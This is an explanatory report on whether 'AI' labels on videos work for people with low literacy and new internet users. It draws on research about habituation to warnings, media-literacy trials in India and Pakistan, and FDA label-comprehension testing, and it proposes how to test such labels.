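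A spoken announcement could also teach viewers what a visual label means. If it plays while the letters "AI" appear in large type, the viewer hears what the letters mean as she sees them, which an icon alone doesn't provide. After enough clips, she might recognise the letters on a muted video. An experiment could test this fairly cheaply by playing the combined notice to people who cannot read, then showing them the letters without sound a few weeks later and asking what they mean.

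## Do people stop noticing labels?

After hearing "A computer made this voice" at the start of enough clips, the woman may learn what the letters "AI" mean, but she may also stop listening to the label. Psychologists call this habituation, which means responding less to something as it is repeated. It could affect written, drawn and spoken labels.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, gives a common explanation for why people respond less to warnings they see repeatedly. When people first see a warning, they form a mental model of it. Each time they see it again, they compare it with that model, and if the two match, they respond less. Some of the response returns if the warning looks different, or if they haven't seen it for a while and the model has faded. People don't choose to do this and may not know it is happening.

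If the woman watches the minister's video and doesn't react to the letters in the corner, habituation is only one possible reason. She may never have noticed the letters, or she may have noticed them and not believed them. She may also be too tired after an hour of scrolling to react to much.

Researchers can tell habituation apart from fatigue, disbelief and never noticing the label. A tired viewer responds weakly even to a new label, but a habituated viewer still responds to it. A viewer who disbelieves a label can still report that it was there. A viewer who never noticed the label didn't react at first either, so researchers must measure from the first exposure to show that a response has fallen.

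She might also ignore the label for a good reason. If every labelled clip she sees is a joke, she may decide that the label doesn't matter. This isn't habituation, because she would still notice the label each time, and a brighter or newer one wouldn't change her mind.

### Ten years of the same cigarette pictures

Canada put large pictorial warnings on cigarette packs in 2001 and kept the same set until 2012. The *ITC Canada National Report* (2013), based on the International Tobacco Control (ITC) Project's long-running survey of smokers, found that the share of smokers who noticed the warnings fell from 55 to 39 per cent, and the share who read or looked at them closely fell from 27 to 17 per cent. Smokers also became less likely to think about the health risks and about quitting.

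On average, noticing fell by less than two percentage points a year. But the first survey took place about a year after the pictures appeared, so it would have missed any steep drop in the first months. Some of the later decline may have happened because the smokers most affected by the pictures quit.

*Changes in effectiveness of cigarette health warnings over time* (Hitchman, Driezen and colleagues, 2013) compared 5,309 smokers in Canada with 6,412 in the United States between 2002 and 2011. The small text warnings on American packs were already 17 years old when the surveys began, yet their effect continued to decline. The Canadian warnings lost more of their effect, probably because they were a novelty at first, but they remained more effective than the American ones throughout.

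Surveys in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia between 2002 and 2006 also found that cigarette warnings lost only some of their effect over time. British smokers noticed and read their new text warnings more than Canadian smokers noticed and read their picture warnings. But when the two were compared at a similar time after their introduction, the Canadian pictures prompted more thoughts about harm and quitting.

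People may look at a warning less and still take it seriously. *Over-Time Impacts of Pictorial Health Warning Labels* (Swayampakala, Thrasher and colleagues, 2018) surveyed smokers every four months for two years after Canada and Australia introduced new, larger picture warnings on cigarette packs in 2012. Attention fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, but thoughts about harm and quitting increased slightly, and more smokers said a warning had stopped them from having a cigarette. The researchers caution that two years may be too short for those responses to wear out.

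Attention fell less among high-income smokers than among low-income smokers. In both countries, thoughts about harm and quitting also increased more among highly educated smokers. An experiment that shows people a warning once, like the American one that found equal gains at every level of education, can't detect a gap that develops later. Swayampakala and colleagues suggest that poorer smokers had fewer resources to act on the warnings. That explanation has little to do with AI labels, so the result justifies testing whether labels lose their effect faster among people with less schooling, but not assuming that they do.

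### What new pictures restored

Guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty advise governments to change warnings periodically. Geoffrey Fong, who leads the ITC Project, says the recommended interval is two to three years. Canada has been much slower, with new warning pictures in 2012 and again in 2024, according to *Evaluating early implementation of the innovative Canadian policy of cigarette stick warnings*.

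The evidence on whether new pictures on cigarette packs help is mixed. Thailand replaced its pictures after about two years, and smokers' thoughts about the risks and their reported behaviour held steady, according to research that Swayampakala and colleagues cite. Australia alternated two sets of pictures each year, but *Longer term impact of cigarette package warnings in Australia* (Li, Borland and colleagues, 2015) found that this didn't seem to reduce wear-out compared with using a single set. The paper suggests that the size of a warning may matter more than its type. Perhaps alternating the sets didn't help because the photographs of diseased bodies were too similar to seem new.

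Before Britain introduced new warnings and standardised packs, 9.4 per cent of smokers said they had skipped a cigarette because of a warning. *The Response of Smokers to Health Warnings on Packs* reports that this rose to 11.7 per cent soon after the change and was 10.9 per cent about two years later. Smokers also noticed the warnings more at first, then less, but still more than before the change. Because the packs and the warnings changed together, we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from the new warnings.

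### Warnings on a computer screen

These surveys depend on what smokers remember noticing. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, a group centred on Brigham Young University in the United States, measured responses to computer security warnings more directly. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* reports that activity in the brain's visual areas fell sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that.

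Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, tested whether people were getting tired. They showed 22 young adults 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary program screenshots six times each, mixed with 20 screenshots that appeared only once. Brain activity in visual areas kept falling up to the sixth viewing. But in almost every region they examined, the screenshots that appeared once produced more activity than the last showing of the repeated images, so tiredness can't explain the fall.

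Some brain regions responded more to warnings than to ordinary screenshots, but their responses to both fell at a similar rate. An alarming message may therefore get more attention at first and still lose it as people see it repeatedly.

Vance and colleagues tracked the eyes of 15 people and scanned their brains over five days. Each day, participants saw 20 warnings four times each in the same design. They also saw 20 others in four versions: with a symbol, on a red background, with a jiggle and with a zoom. Over the five days, their eyes settled on fewer points and their brain activity fell, though both partly recovered overnight. Responses to the changing warnings fell more slowly.

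Participants saw 260 images a day while lying in a scanner, which is very different from using a phone. So the researchers also ran a three-week field study in which 102 students used their own Android phones to download and rank three apps each weekday. Before each download, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had to pass a quiz on these rules before they started.

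Participants saw about five warnings a day. Some always saw the same design, while others saw a design that changed each time. The table compares the results with those from Canadian cigarette packs.

| What researchers measured | At the start | At the end | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian smokers who noticed pack warnings (ITC Project) | 55% | 39% | About nine years |
| Points where the eyes settled on a computer warning (Vance and colleagues) | 9.1 | 7.4 | Five days |
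| Risky apps rejected, fixed warning (Vance and colleagues) | 87% | 55% | Three weeks |
| Risky apps rejected, changing warning (Vance and colleagues) | 87% | 76% | Three weeks |

The rows measure different things, so they don't show how many viewings it takes for a label to stop working. For example, a smoker can remember noticing a warning they only glanced at, and a student can look straight at a warning and still download the app.

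In the field study, Vance and colleagues measured what students did and inferred that habituation was the reason. They didn't track the students' eyes, so some may have read every warning but become less careful because nothing bad had happened, or because rejecting an app meant finding another one. But students who saw changing warnings had the same reasons to be careless as those who saw unchanging ones, and they did much better. That suggests inattention was part of the problem, although a moving or colourful warning might also have seemed more serious.

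Earlier research on computer warnings often relied on weaker evidence. In one experiment that Vance and colleagues review, 81 per cent of participants ignored a warning about a download, and just over half of those later blamed their daily exposure to warnings. But people may not know why they ignored something, especially if habituation is automatic. In another experiment, showing a message more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it to about a third. Someone who has seen "AI GENERATED" many times might similarly miss a change to "AI MODIFIED", even if she can read both.

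### What is known about AI labels

Most experiments on AI labels last a single session, in which people see between one post and a couple of dozen. They show how people respond to labels they have little experience with, and the effects could shrink or grow over months of use.

Eye tracking shows that people take in an AI label when there is little else to look at. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, showed 30 people AI-generated and real faces in a laboratory. Some faces had no label, and others were labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", sometimes wrongly. The researchers tracked participants' eyes and recorded electrical activity from their scalps.

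Labelled faces produced a stronger brain response within about a third of a second, whether or not the label was correct. Participants also looked at more points on the labelled faces, but more briefly at each, and their total viewing time didn't increase. A label may therefore change how people divide their attention.

The experiment didn't test the effect of repetition, and a single face on a laboratory screen is much easier to study than a video in a feed. The people interviewed for *Signals of Provenance* often overlooked the labels in real apps.

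In *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, Irfan (2026) predicts that people will tune out AI labels as they become common. He compares them to website cookie notices, which many people now accept by habit. The prediction is reasonable, but his article is an opinion piece and contains no measurements of AI labels.

Comparisons with computer warnings could overstate or understate how much people stop noticing AI labels. A permission warning interrupts people and makes them choose, while an AI badge sits in a corner and requires no response. Far fewer people may notice the badge to begin with, so attention to it would have less room to fall. But a viewer might also see many more AI labels in a day than the five or so warnings the students saw.

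People could stop noticing spoken labels too. Kirwan and colleagues cite several studies in which the brain's response to sounds weakened with repetition. A user who hears the same recorded sentence before every third clip might learn to wait for it to end or swipe past it.

### Learning a sign while tuning it out

Most research on computer warnings leaves out a benefit of repetition. Kirwan and colleagues contrast these warnings with advertising, where a widely accepted theory holds that an advertisement becomes more effective as people get to know it ("wear-in"), then less effective as they tire of it ("wear-out"). With security warnings, they say, repetition reduces attention from the start.

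The difference may depend partly on what people already know. The participants in the computer studies were familiar with computers and could read the warnings, so they probably had little to learn from seeing one again. A newcomer who has never seen the letters "AI" has to see them repeatedly before they mean anything. For her, an AI label may work more like an unfamiliar advertisement, which becomes more effective with repetition before it becomes less effective. This is a guess based on two separate fields of research.

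A user is most likely to learn the AI label from clips of impossible scenes, such as cats driving buses, but she also learns from them that the label appears on things that don't matter.

She could therefore learn to ignore the letters at the same time as she learns what they mean. If they then appeared on the minister's video, she might not notice them, or she might notice them and assume the video is another harmless clip.

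However, she could stop noticing the label and still remember what it means. If the minister's announcement surprised her, she might look for the letters and understand them at once. A familiar label could still help people who already have doubts. It would be less useful for raising doubts, which is what she needs when a cousin she trusts sends her a convincing clip.

Changing the label's appearance would keep people noticing it for longer but could make it harder to learn. The students in the field study could read the list of permissions in every design, so they could still understand it when the colour or layout changed. The young man who can't read knows "AI" only as a shape. If the shape changed each week, he would have to work out each time that it was the same label.

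Some changes would cause him more trouble than others. A jiggle or a zoom leaves the letters as they are, but if the symbol changed, he would have to learn the label again. A red background might keep the shape but suggest danger, as red on a pill bottle did to many of the patients with low literacy in Louisiana. The computer experiments don't show how much he would have to relearn after each change, because their participants didn't have to learn an unfamiliar sign.

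Platforms already use different labels, and Irfan argues that this forces people to relearn what the labels mean. This variety probably does little to prevent habituation, because each app's label stays the same. Someone who uses only TikTok sees one design every time, and if they also use Instagram, they have a second to learn.

### Label everything, or only deepfakes?

China's rules call for labels on all AI-generated content in public online spaces, while the EU requires a displayed label on deepfake images, video and sound. This difference affects how often people see labels and on what content.

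Suppose the woman watches 100 clips a day, of which 20 are AI-made, including two deepfakes that could pass for real footage. She would see 140 labels a week if platforms labelled every AI-made clip, and 14 if they labelled only the deepfakes. The students in the field study saw about 24 warnings a week, and those with the fixed design became much less careful within three weeks. The woman's viewing figures are invented, but if platforms labelled every AI-made clip, people could see many more labels than the students saw warnings.

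Showing fewer labels would also give viewers' attention more time to recover between them. In the field study, students were more likely to reject a risky app when they hadn't seen a warning for a day or more. And if labels appeared only on clips that looked real, viewers would have less reason to dismiss them as marks on jokes and cartoons.

But labelling only deepfakes would remove the examples that most easily teach newcomers what the label means. The woman would see the letters "AI" only on clips that looked real, where nothing in the picture suggested what they meant. The cats driving buses would have no label, so if her nephew had told her that "AI" marks computer-made videos, she might conclude that he was wrong or that the label was unreliable. She might also see only about five labels a week, if platforms caught just a third of the deepfakes, as in the August 2026 sample of posts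 on sensitive subjects.

A deepfakes-only rule would also require someone to decide which clips could pass for real. That is easy for a cartoon cat, but a generated flood or street fight may look fake to a video editor and real to someone new to the internet. A platform that labels everything made with AI avoids that decision, though it still has to detect the content and decide how much AI editing counts. If it catches nearly all AI content, a missing label becomes stronger evidence that a clip wasn't made with AI, whereas under a deepfakes-only rule an unlabelled clip could still be AI-made.

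Wide labelling would also put labels on more true claims, and people in the experiments tended to believe true claims less when they were labelled. A rule covering only deepfakes would not fully avoid this, because a realistic AI-made video of a minister could carry a true message.

Labelling all AI content seems better for viewers who don't yet know what the label means, because they can't benefit from its rarity until they do. Labelling only deepfakes is more useful for viewers who already know the label. In a country where millions of people are coming online, a platform has both kinds of viewer.

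### A label that never leaves the screen

In April 2026, India proposed replacing its requirement for a prominent label with one for "continuous and clearly visible display" throughout the content. The proposal was probably still pending in late August. ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026) noted that a label shown only in the opening seconds would no longer be enough.

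Continuous display has clear advantages for people who read slowly or not at all. The woman can take as long as she needs to recognise the letters. If she wonders about the video only when the minister mentions her ration, the label is still there to check. Her nephew can walk in halfway through and read it to her. If the label is part of the picture, it also remains if someone cuts the start of the video.

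The argument against keeping a label on screen throughout a clip is that people may stop noticing it because it never changes, unlike a label that appears partway through. A label that reappears at intervals, as the EU code prefers, gives viewers another chance to notice it each time, but anyone who looks between appearances won't see it.

Continuous display could also make the letters easier to mistake for a television channel's logo, which often stays in a corner throughout a programme.

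The computer-warning experiments can't settle whether continuous display makes people stop noticing labels. In the laboratory, participants saw each warning repeatedly for three seconds at a time, and researchers measured how their responses changed between showings. A label that stays on screen for two minutes is one long exposure, which may affect attention differently from 40 short ones. Even if people stopped noticing it during a clip, they would have had the same chance to see it in the opening seconds as they would with a label that then disappeared. Continuous display would be worse if long exposure to the letters in one clip made people less likely to notice them in the next.

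## What could make labels work better, and how should they be tested?

An "AI" label can mean nothing to viewers who don't know that software can imitate a minister, even if it stays on screen for his whole speech. Someone would first have to teach them that. There seem to be no published trials of lessons about AI labels for such viewers, but researchers in India and Pakistan have tested lessons about false news on thousands of people.

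### Short lessons

In 2017 Facebook showed users in 14 countries a list of tips for spotting false news, such as being sceptical of shocking headlines. Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, tested six similar tips during India's 2019 election. Their online sample had 3,273 Hindi speakers, of whom 76 per cent were graduates and 90 per cent used WhatsApp. The tips reduced the share who rated false headlines as accurate from 49 to 44 per cent, and the share who rated mainstream headlines as accurate from 63 to 60 per cent. People became about 17 per cent better at telling the two apart, but the researchers found no detectable effect a few weeks later.

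The same team sent interviewers to 3,744 people in a largely rural part of Uttar Pradesh to give the tips and read the headlines aloud. The tips made no detectable difference there. Reading can't have been the only obstacle, since nobody had to read. But only 11 per cent of these people used WhatsApp, so most were getting advice about a task they had never done. Those who did use it seemed to respond much like the online sample, although there were too few of them to be sure.

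For *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, Badrinathan (2021) recruited 1,224 people who were already online. They lived in and around the city of Gaya in Bihar, and each had their own phone, WhatsApp and at least six months of internet access. Only a fifth of the households interviewers approached had anyone who qualified. Some new users in the state had great faith in their phones. A woman in another town, who had recently bought a smartphone, told Badrinathan that when it showed her news from far away, "I feel like God is directly communicating with me".

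During a home visit of up to an hour, interviewers showed participants how to trace the origin of a picture and use a fact-checking website. They also corrected four false political stories and left a flyer with six tips. A comparison group learned about plastic pollution instead. Two weeks later, the trained group was no better on average at identifying 12 false stories. Supporters of the ruling party had become slightly worse at spotting false stories that favoured it, while other people had improved.

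The conditions were difficult. The visits took place during an election, when canvassers were also knocking on doors, and fewer than 10 per cent of participants believed half of the false stories, so there was little to correct. Badrinathan didn't measure whether anyone used the fact-checking tools between the two visits.

*Countering misinformation on social media through educational interventions* (Ali and Qazi, 2023) compared two lessons among 750 social media users from low- and middle-income areas of Lahore, Pakistan. One group watched a three-minute Urdu video about the signs of fake news. Another watched the video and then reviewed three fake stories with an interviewer, who told them whether they had judged each one correctly and pointed out the clues.

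The video alone had no detectable effect. People who also received the feedback became better at identifying fake news by 0.14 standard deviations, which is at most seven more correct answers per hundred fake stories. The effect was at least as large in the second follow-up survey, four to six weeks after the first. Ali and Qazi found that men and people with better digital skills accounted for most of the gain. Women who received the feedback tended to become more suspicious of true and fake stories alike, rather than better at telling them apart.

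### A course that lasted four months

The largest improvement came from a much longer programme. For *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues worked with a government agency in Bihar to enrol 13,592 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. Students in about half of the villages took four 90-minute classes on health misinformation, with homework in between, while the rest took classes in conversational English.

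Students offered the misinformation course were 0.32 standard deviations better than the others at judging which claims were true and which were worth sharing. In a phone survey of 2,059 students four months later, those offered the course were still 0.26 standard deviations better at telling true claims from false ones. They were also better at judging political news, which the course hadn't covered.

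| Lesson | Contact time | Practice or feedback | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips read aloud in Uttar Pradesh (Guess and colleagues) | A few minutes | None | None detected |
| Home visit in Gaya (Badrinathan) | Up to an hour | Demonstrations and corrected stories | None on average |
| Video in Lahore (Ali and Qazi) | Three minutes | None | None detected |
| Video and feedback in Lahore (Ali and Qazi) | Three minutes, plus a conversation | Feedback on each person's own answers | 0.14 on fake news |
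| Course in Bihar (Amar and colleagues) | Six hours over about four months | Discussion, role play and homework | 0.32 on judging and sharing claims |

A video followed by a short conversation worked in Lahore, while a visit of up to an hour did not work in Gaya, so the length of a lesson alone doesn't explain whether it helped. In both lessons that helped, people practised making judgements or found out where their own had gone wrong. That may be why they worked, but the trials also differed in age group, subject and timing. The Bihar course combined repetition, classmates, trained teachers and a government certificate, and we can't tell from the trial which of these mattered.

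Media literacy lessons had an effect in Lahore and in the educated Indian sample, so Amar and colleagues are too sweeping when they write that all earlier trials in the Global South found none. Democratic Erosion's *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (2024) reviewed nine trials and concluded that such lessons work in some cases but not all.

Only 11.5 per cent of the students in Bihar owned a phone and 19 per cent used the internet. Many of them will be first-time users in a few years, so schools could teach them what an AI label means before they see one. But a school course wouldn't reach the woman with the minister's video, who probably left school long ago or never went.

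### Relatives, local workers and tiplines

A student who took the course might still teach her what they learned. Parents of the students in the misinformation classes also became better at telling true information from false, even though the parents didn't attend. In the last session, students had rehearsed what to say to a parent who repeats a false claim over dinner. This is encouraging evidence that the woman's nephew could teach her what AI labels mean, provided someone had taught him correctly.

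Community leaders might reach more people. *Understanding the Impact of Digital Literacy on Misinformation in Pakistan* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2026) describes a project on fake audio messages that imitate public figures. The researchers tested awareness messages spread by influential people within communities with low digital literacy, but the summary gives no results. The choice of messenger would matter a lot, since villagers in India often adopted the views of high-status neighbours, whether or not the neighbours were right.

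Another option is a tipline, a phone number where people can forward suspicious messages to a fact-checker. It can work even on encrypted apps because the user chooses to send the message. A tipline could reply with a voice note, which the woman wouldn't have to read. But it helps only people who are already suspicious, and a reply may come too late to stop them forwarding the clip.

*Countering Deepfake Misinformation Among Low Digital Literacy Populations* (Ali, Qazi and Raza, 2023) is a registered trial in Lahore with 2,800 planned participants. Some were to receive a lesson on using a fact-checking service. Other groups were to receive tips, a reminder about accuracy, or examples of the tricks that creators of misinformation use. The registry entry, last updated in January 2024, lists no results.

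Explaining an AI label should take less time than teaching someone to judge the news, because there is only one sign to learn. South African patients with little schooling remembered most medicine pictures three weeks after an explanation. Convincing someone that a computer can imitate a real person is harder. A local health worker could demonstrate this with a short AI video of herself, marked with the letters "AI", in which she appears to say something silly that she never said. She could then show a few clips, ask people what the letters mean on each, and correct their answers, as the interviewers did in Lahore.

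Nobody seems to have tested that lesson on new internet users. The closest evidence comes from *Digital literacy interventions can boost humans in discerning deepfakes*, an experiment with 1,200 Americans that compared five kinds of training, including an explanation of how deepfakes are made. The training improved people's ability to spot deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real images.

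### How American regulators test medicine labels

Designers of AI labels also need to know whether the labels work for people with low literacy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes requires such evidence before a company can sell a medicine without a prescription. Federal rules say ordinary people, "including individuals of low comprehension", must be likely to understand the medicine's label.

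The agency's guidance, *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010), describes how to run the test. The company first decides which messages matter most and what share of people must understand each one, with higher targets where a mistake would be more dangerous. It then recruits a varied group that includes people with low literacy, in proportion to their share of the US population, and checks participants' reading with a validated test. The FDA warns that schooling is not a reliable substitute for that test.

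Interviewers can ask the questions aloud, so that someone who understands the label doesn't fail because she can't read the questionnaire. Many questions describe an imaginary person. For example, the participant hears that John has diabetes and wants to take a medicine, and says whether that is okay. The interviewer then asks why, because someone who guesses has a 50% chance of getting the first answer right.

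The FDA has also run such a test itself. It wrote a model label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, so that manufacturers wouldn't each have to develop one. BioCentury's *FDA removes a barrier to OTC naloxone development* reports that this was the first time the agency had developed and tested a label to support a non-prescription product. Researchers interviewed 710 people, and the FDA's review counts 237 of them as having low literacy. RAPS's *FDA labeling study helps clear path for OTC naloxone* reports that the label met six of eight targets, which ranged from 80 to 90 per cent.

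The FDA's method would need to change to suit AI labels. Its low-literacy group consists of people who read at about a US fourth- to eighth-grade level, and companies may exclude anyone who can't read English. A test of AI labels would have to include people who can't read at all.

The second change concerns attention. Participants in an FDA study know they should look at the label, and the agency says the results don't predict how people will use the medicine. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* notes that often about 90 per cent or more of people understand a single statement on a label, but fewer may follow it when they choose or use the product. The gap could be much wider for a small badge on a video that someone watches for ten seconds.

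### A test for AI labels

Researchers would have to recruit participants face to face, because online panels leave out low-literacy and first-time internet users. The trials in Gaya and Lahore show that interviewers can find new internet users by going from house to house. Researchers should recruit separate groups of people who can't read, people who read with difficulty, and people who read well but have only just come online, and report each group's results separately.

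A short reading test in the participant's own language would sort people into these groups. The interviewer could measure digital skill by asking them to do a task on a phone, such as opening a post's description. Self-ratings would be a poor substitute. *Nutrition Label Literacy, Socio-Demographic Correlates, and Perceived Barriers Among Adult Consumers*, a study in Islamabad, found that 73 per cent of shoppers who felt confident about reading food labels scored in the "limited or marginal" range on a test.

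Each participant would then scroll through a feed on an ordinary phone, ideally in an app they already use, with the sound on or off as they prefer. Some clips would arrive as forwarded messages. The feed would mix real and AI-made footage, with true and false claims in both, and some of the AI-made clips would have no label. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of the label designs or to a comparison group that sees the same clips without any labels.

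The order of the questions matters, because asking about a label draws attention to it. The interviewer could begin with "Tell me what you saw" and ask whether the event really happened. She would point to the label only after that, and ask, "What does this tell you?" and "What makes you think so?" Two people who didn't know which group each participant was in would score the recorded answers.

| Score | What the researchers record | Main comparison |
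|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Whether the person mentions the label or recalls it before the interviewer points to it | Label designs |
| Comprehension | Whether the person explains it correctly in their own words | A pass mark set in advance |
| Dangerous confusion | Whether the person thinks it means "real", "official" or "checked" | A low limit set in advance |
| Judgement | Whether the person accepts true claims and rejects false ones | The group without labels |
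| False reassurance | Whether the person believes unlabelled fakes more often | The group without labels |

Comprehension tests for labels should have a pass mark, like those ISO and ANSI use for symbols. The judgement score has to include true claims, because a score based only on fake stories would have missed that the women in Lahore were growing more suspicious of true ones.

Some participants may also try to please the interviewer. Ali and Qazi checked for this in Lahore by including invented stories with some features of true news, and found no sign that people were calling everything fake. A test of AI labels could include a decoy, such as a made-up television logo in the corner of a real clip. If many people say the logo also means "made by a computer", they are probably giving the answer they think the interviewer wants.

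The researchers should return after several weeks with new clips, at first without reminding participants what the label means. Such visits are practical even outside online panels, since Ali and Qazi reached 744 of their 750 participants in the second follow-up survey. At the end, interviewers would explain which clips were fake, so that nobody was left believing that the ration was about to stop.

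### Is 43 out of 50 good enough?

Suppose that 50 people with low literacy take the test and 43 of them explain an icon correctly. That is 86 per cent, just above ANSI's pass mark of 85 per cent. But another 50 people might easily have given a few more or fewer correct answers, so the result needs a margin of error. A common way to calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval for a share is the Wilson formula:

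(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share who answered correctly (0.86), *n* is the number of people (50) and *z* is 1.96. The interval runs from about 74 to 93 per cent. The icon's true score may be well above or well below the pass mark, so the test hasn't shown that it passes.

The FDA's guidance deals with this by requiring the bottom of the interval, not just the score, to be above the target. To clear 85 per cent, at least 48 out of 50 people would have to answer correctly, or 180 out of 200. But if the score stayed at 86 per cent, it would take about 4,900 people to show that the icon passed, so designers would do better to improve the icon than to keep testing it.

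Under the rule, the instruction "Call 911 immediately" on the naloxone label narrowly missed its target of 90 per cent. According to an abstract from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (2020), 90.3 per cent of participants understood it, but the interval ran from 87.9 to 92.4 per cent, so its lower end was below the target. The FDA still judged the label as a whole adequate for developing a product, which suggests that a missed target can lead to a closer look without ruling out the whole design.

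These numbers apply to each group the label has to serve. A study of 1,000 participants provides little evidence about non-readers if only 50 of them can't read.

Small differences in false reassurance are harder to detect. If labels raised belief in unlabelled fakes from 50 to 55 per cent, researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, assuming each person judged one clip. They would need fewer people if each judged several.

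### How many deepfakes would a good label flag?

Even an icon that passed testing would help only when a platform applied it and the viewer noticed it. In the August 2026 sample of posts on sensitive subjects, platforms had labelled about a third of the deepfakes. Suppose viewers notice half of those labels and understand half of the ones they notice. Both rates are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for people with low literacy.

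| Step | Deepfakes remaining out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A platform applies a label | 33 |
| The viewer notices it (assumed to be half) | 17 |
| The viewer understands it (assumed to be half) | 8 |

Viewers would then take in a warning on about 8 in 100 deepfakes. Because the sample of deepfakes was small, the range is about 5 to 12 even if both assumptions are right. For the label to work, viewers would also have to believe it and let it affect their judgement.

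If everyone who noticed the label understood it, the figure would rise from 8 to about 17. If comprehension stayed the same but platforms labelled nine in ten deepfakes, it would rise to about 22. A better icon therefore can't make up for poor coverage. The two effects multiply, so making both improvements would bring the figure to 45.

### Should testing be compulsory?

One obvious objection to this testing is its cost. When the FDA issued its guidance, experts told the trade publication Pink Sheet that drug companies might need much larger and more expensive studies (*Label Comprehension Guidance May Improve Switch Outlook*). A drug company can recover that money by selling the medicine, but a local newspaper or a small video app earns nothing from an AI label. If every organisation had to test its own design, some might stop using AI-made video and others might ignore the rule.

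As with the naloxone label, a regulator could pay for one good test and let everyone use the design that passes. The European Commission has already tested its free icons, so it would mainly need to include people with low literacy in its tests and publish the results. Organisations that adopted the tested icon would not need to provide further evidence, but a large platform that preferred its own label would have to test it.

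Small studies can also rule out bad designs. *An Innovative Health Literacy Approach Designed to Improve Patient Understanding* describes a comprehension test of a medicine leaflet with 59 people, about a quarter of whom had limited health literacy. A test of that size can't show that an icon narrowly passes, but it would show if most people mistook the icon for a channel logo.

Labels should be tested in each language, because a spoken notice that is clear in Hindi may not be clear in Tamil. India's constitution lists 22 languages, so testing 200 people with low literacy in each one would take 4,400 interviews. That is a lot for a start-up but not for a government or a company such as Meta or Google. The university researchers who ran the Bihar course surveyed about three times as many students in person before it began. The larger study of false reassurance might be needed in only a few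 languages, with smaller comprehension tests in the rest.

A more serious objection is that testing would delay labels. Video generators improve every few months, and people would see more unlabelled deepfakes if platforms had to wait for test results. The FDA can keep a medicine off the shelves until its label is ready, but nobody can stop deepfakes from circulating while a label is tested. Regulators could instead let platforms keep their present labels during testing and set a deadline for publishing the results. The tests wouldn't go out of date with each new generator, because the meaning of "a computer made this" stays the same.

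A strict pass mark could also backfire. Perhaps no wordless icon for AI will reach 85 per cent among people who can't read, and banning every icon that failed would leave them with less than they have now. It would be safer to require platforms to publish each group's scores and to withdraw only labels that many people take to mean "real" or "checked". An icon that most non-readers don't understand could stay, with a spoken notice added for them.
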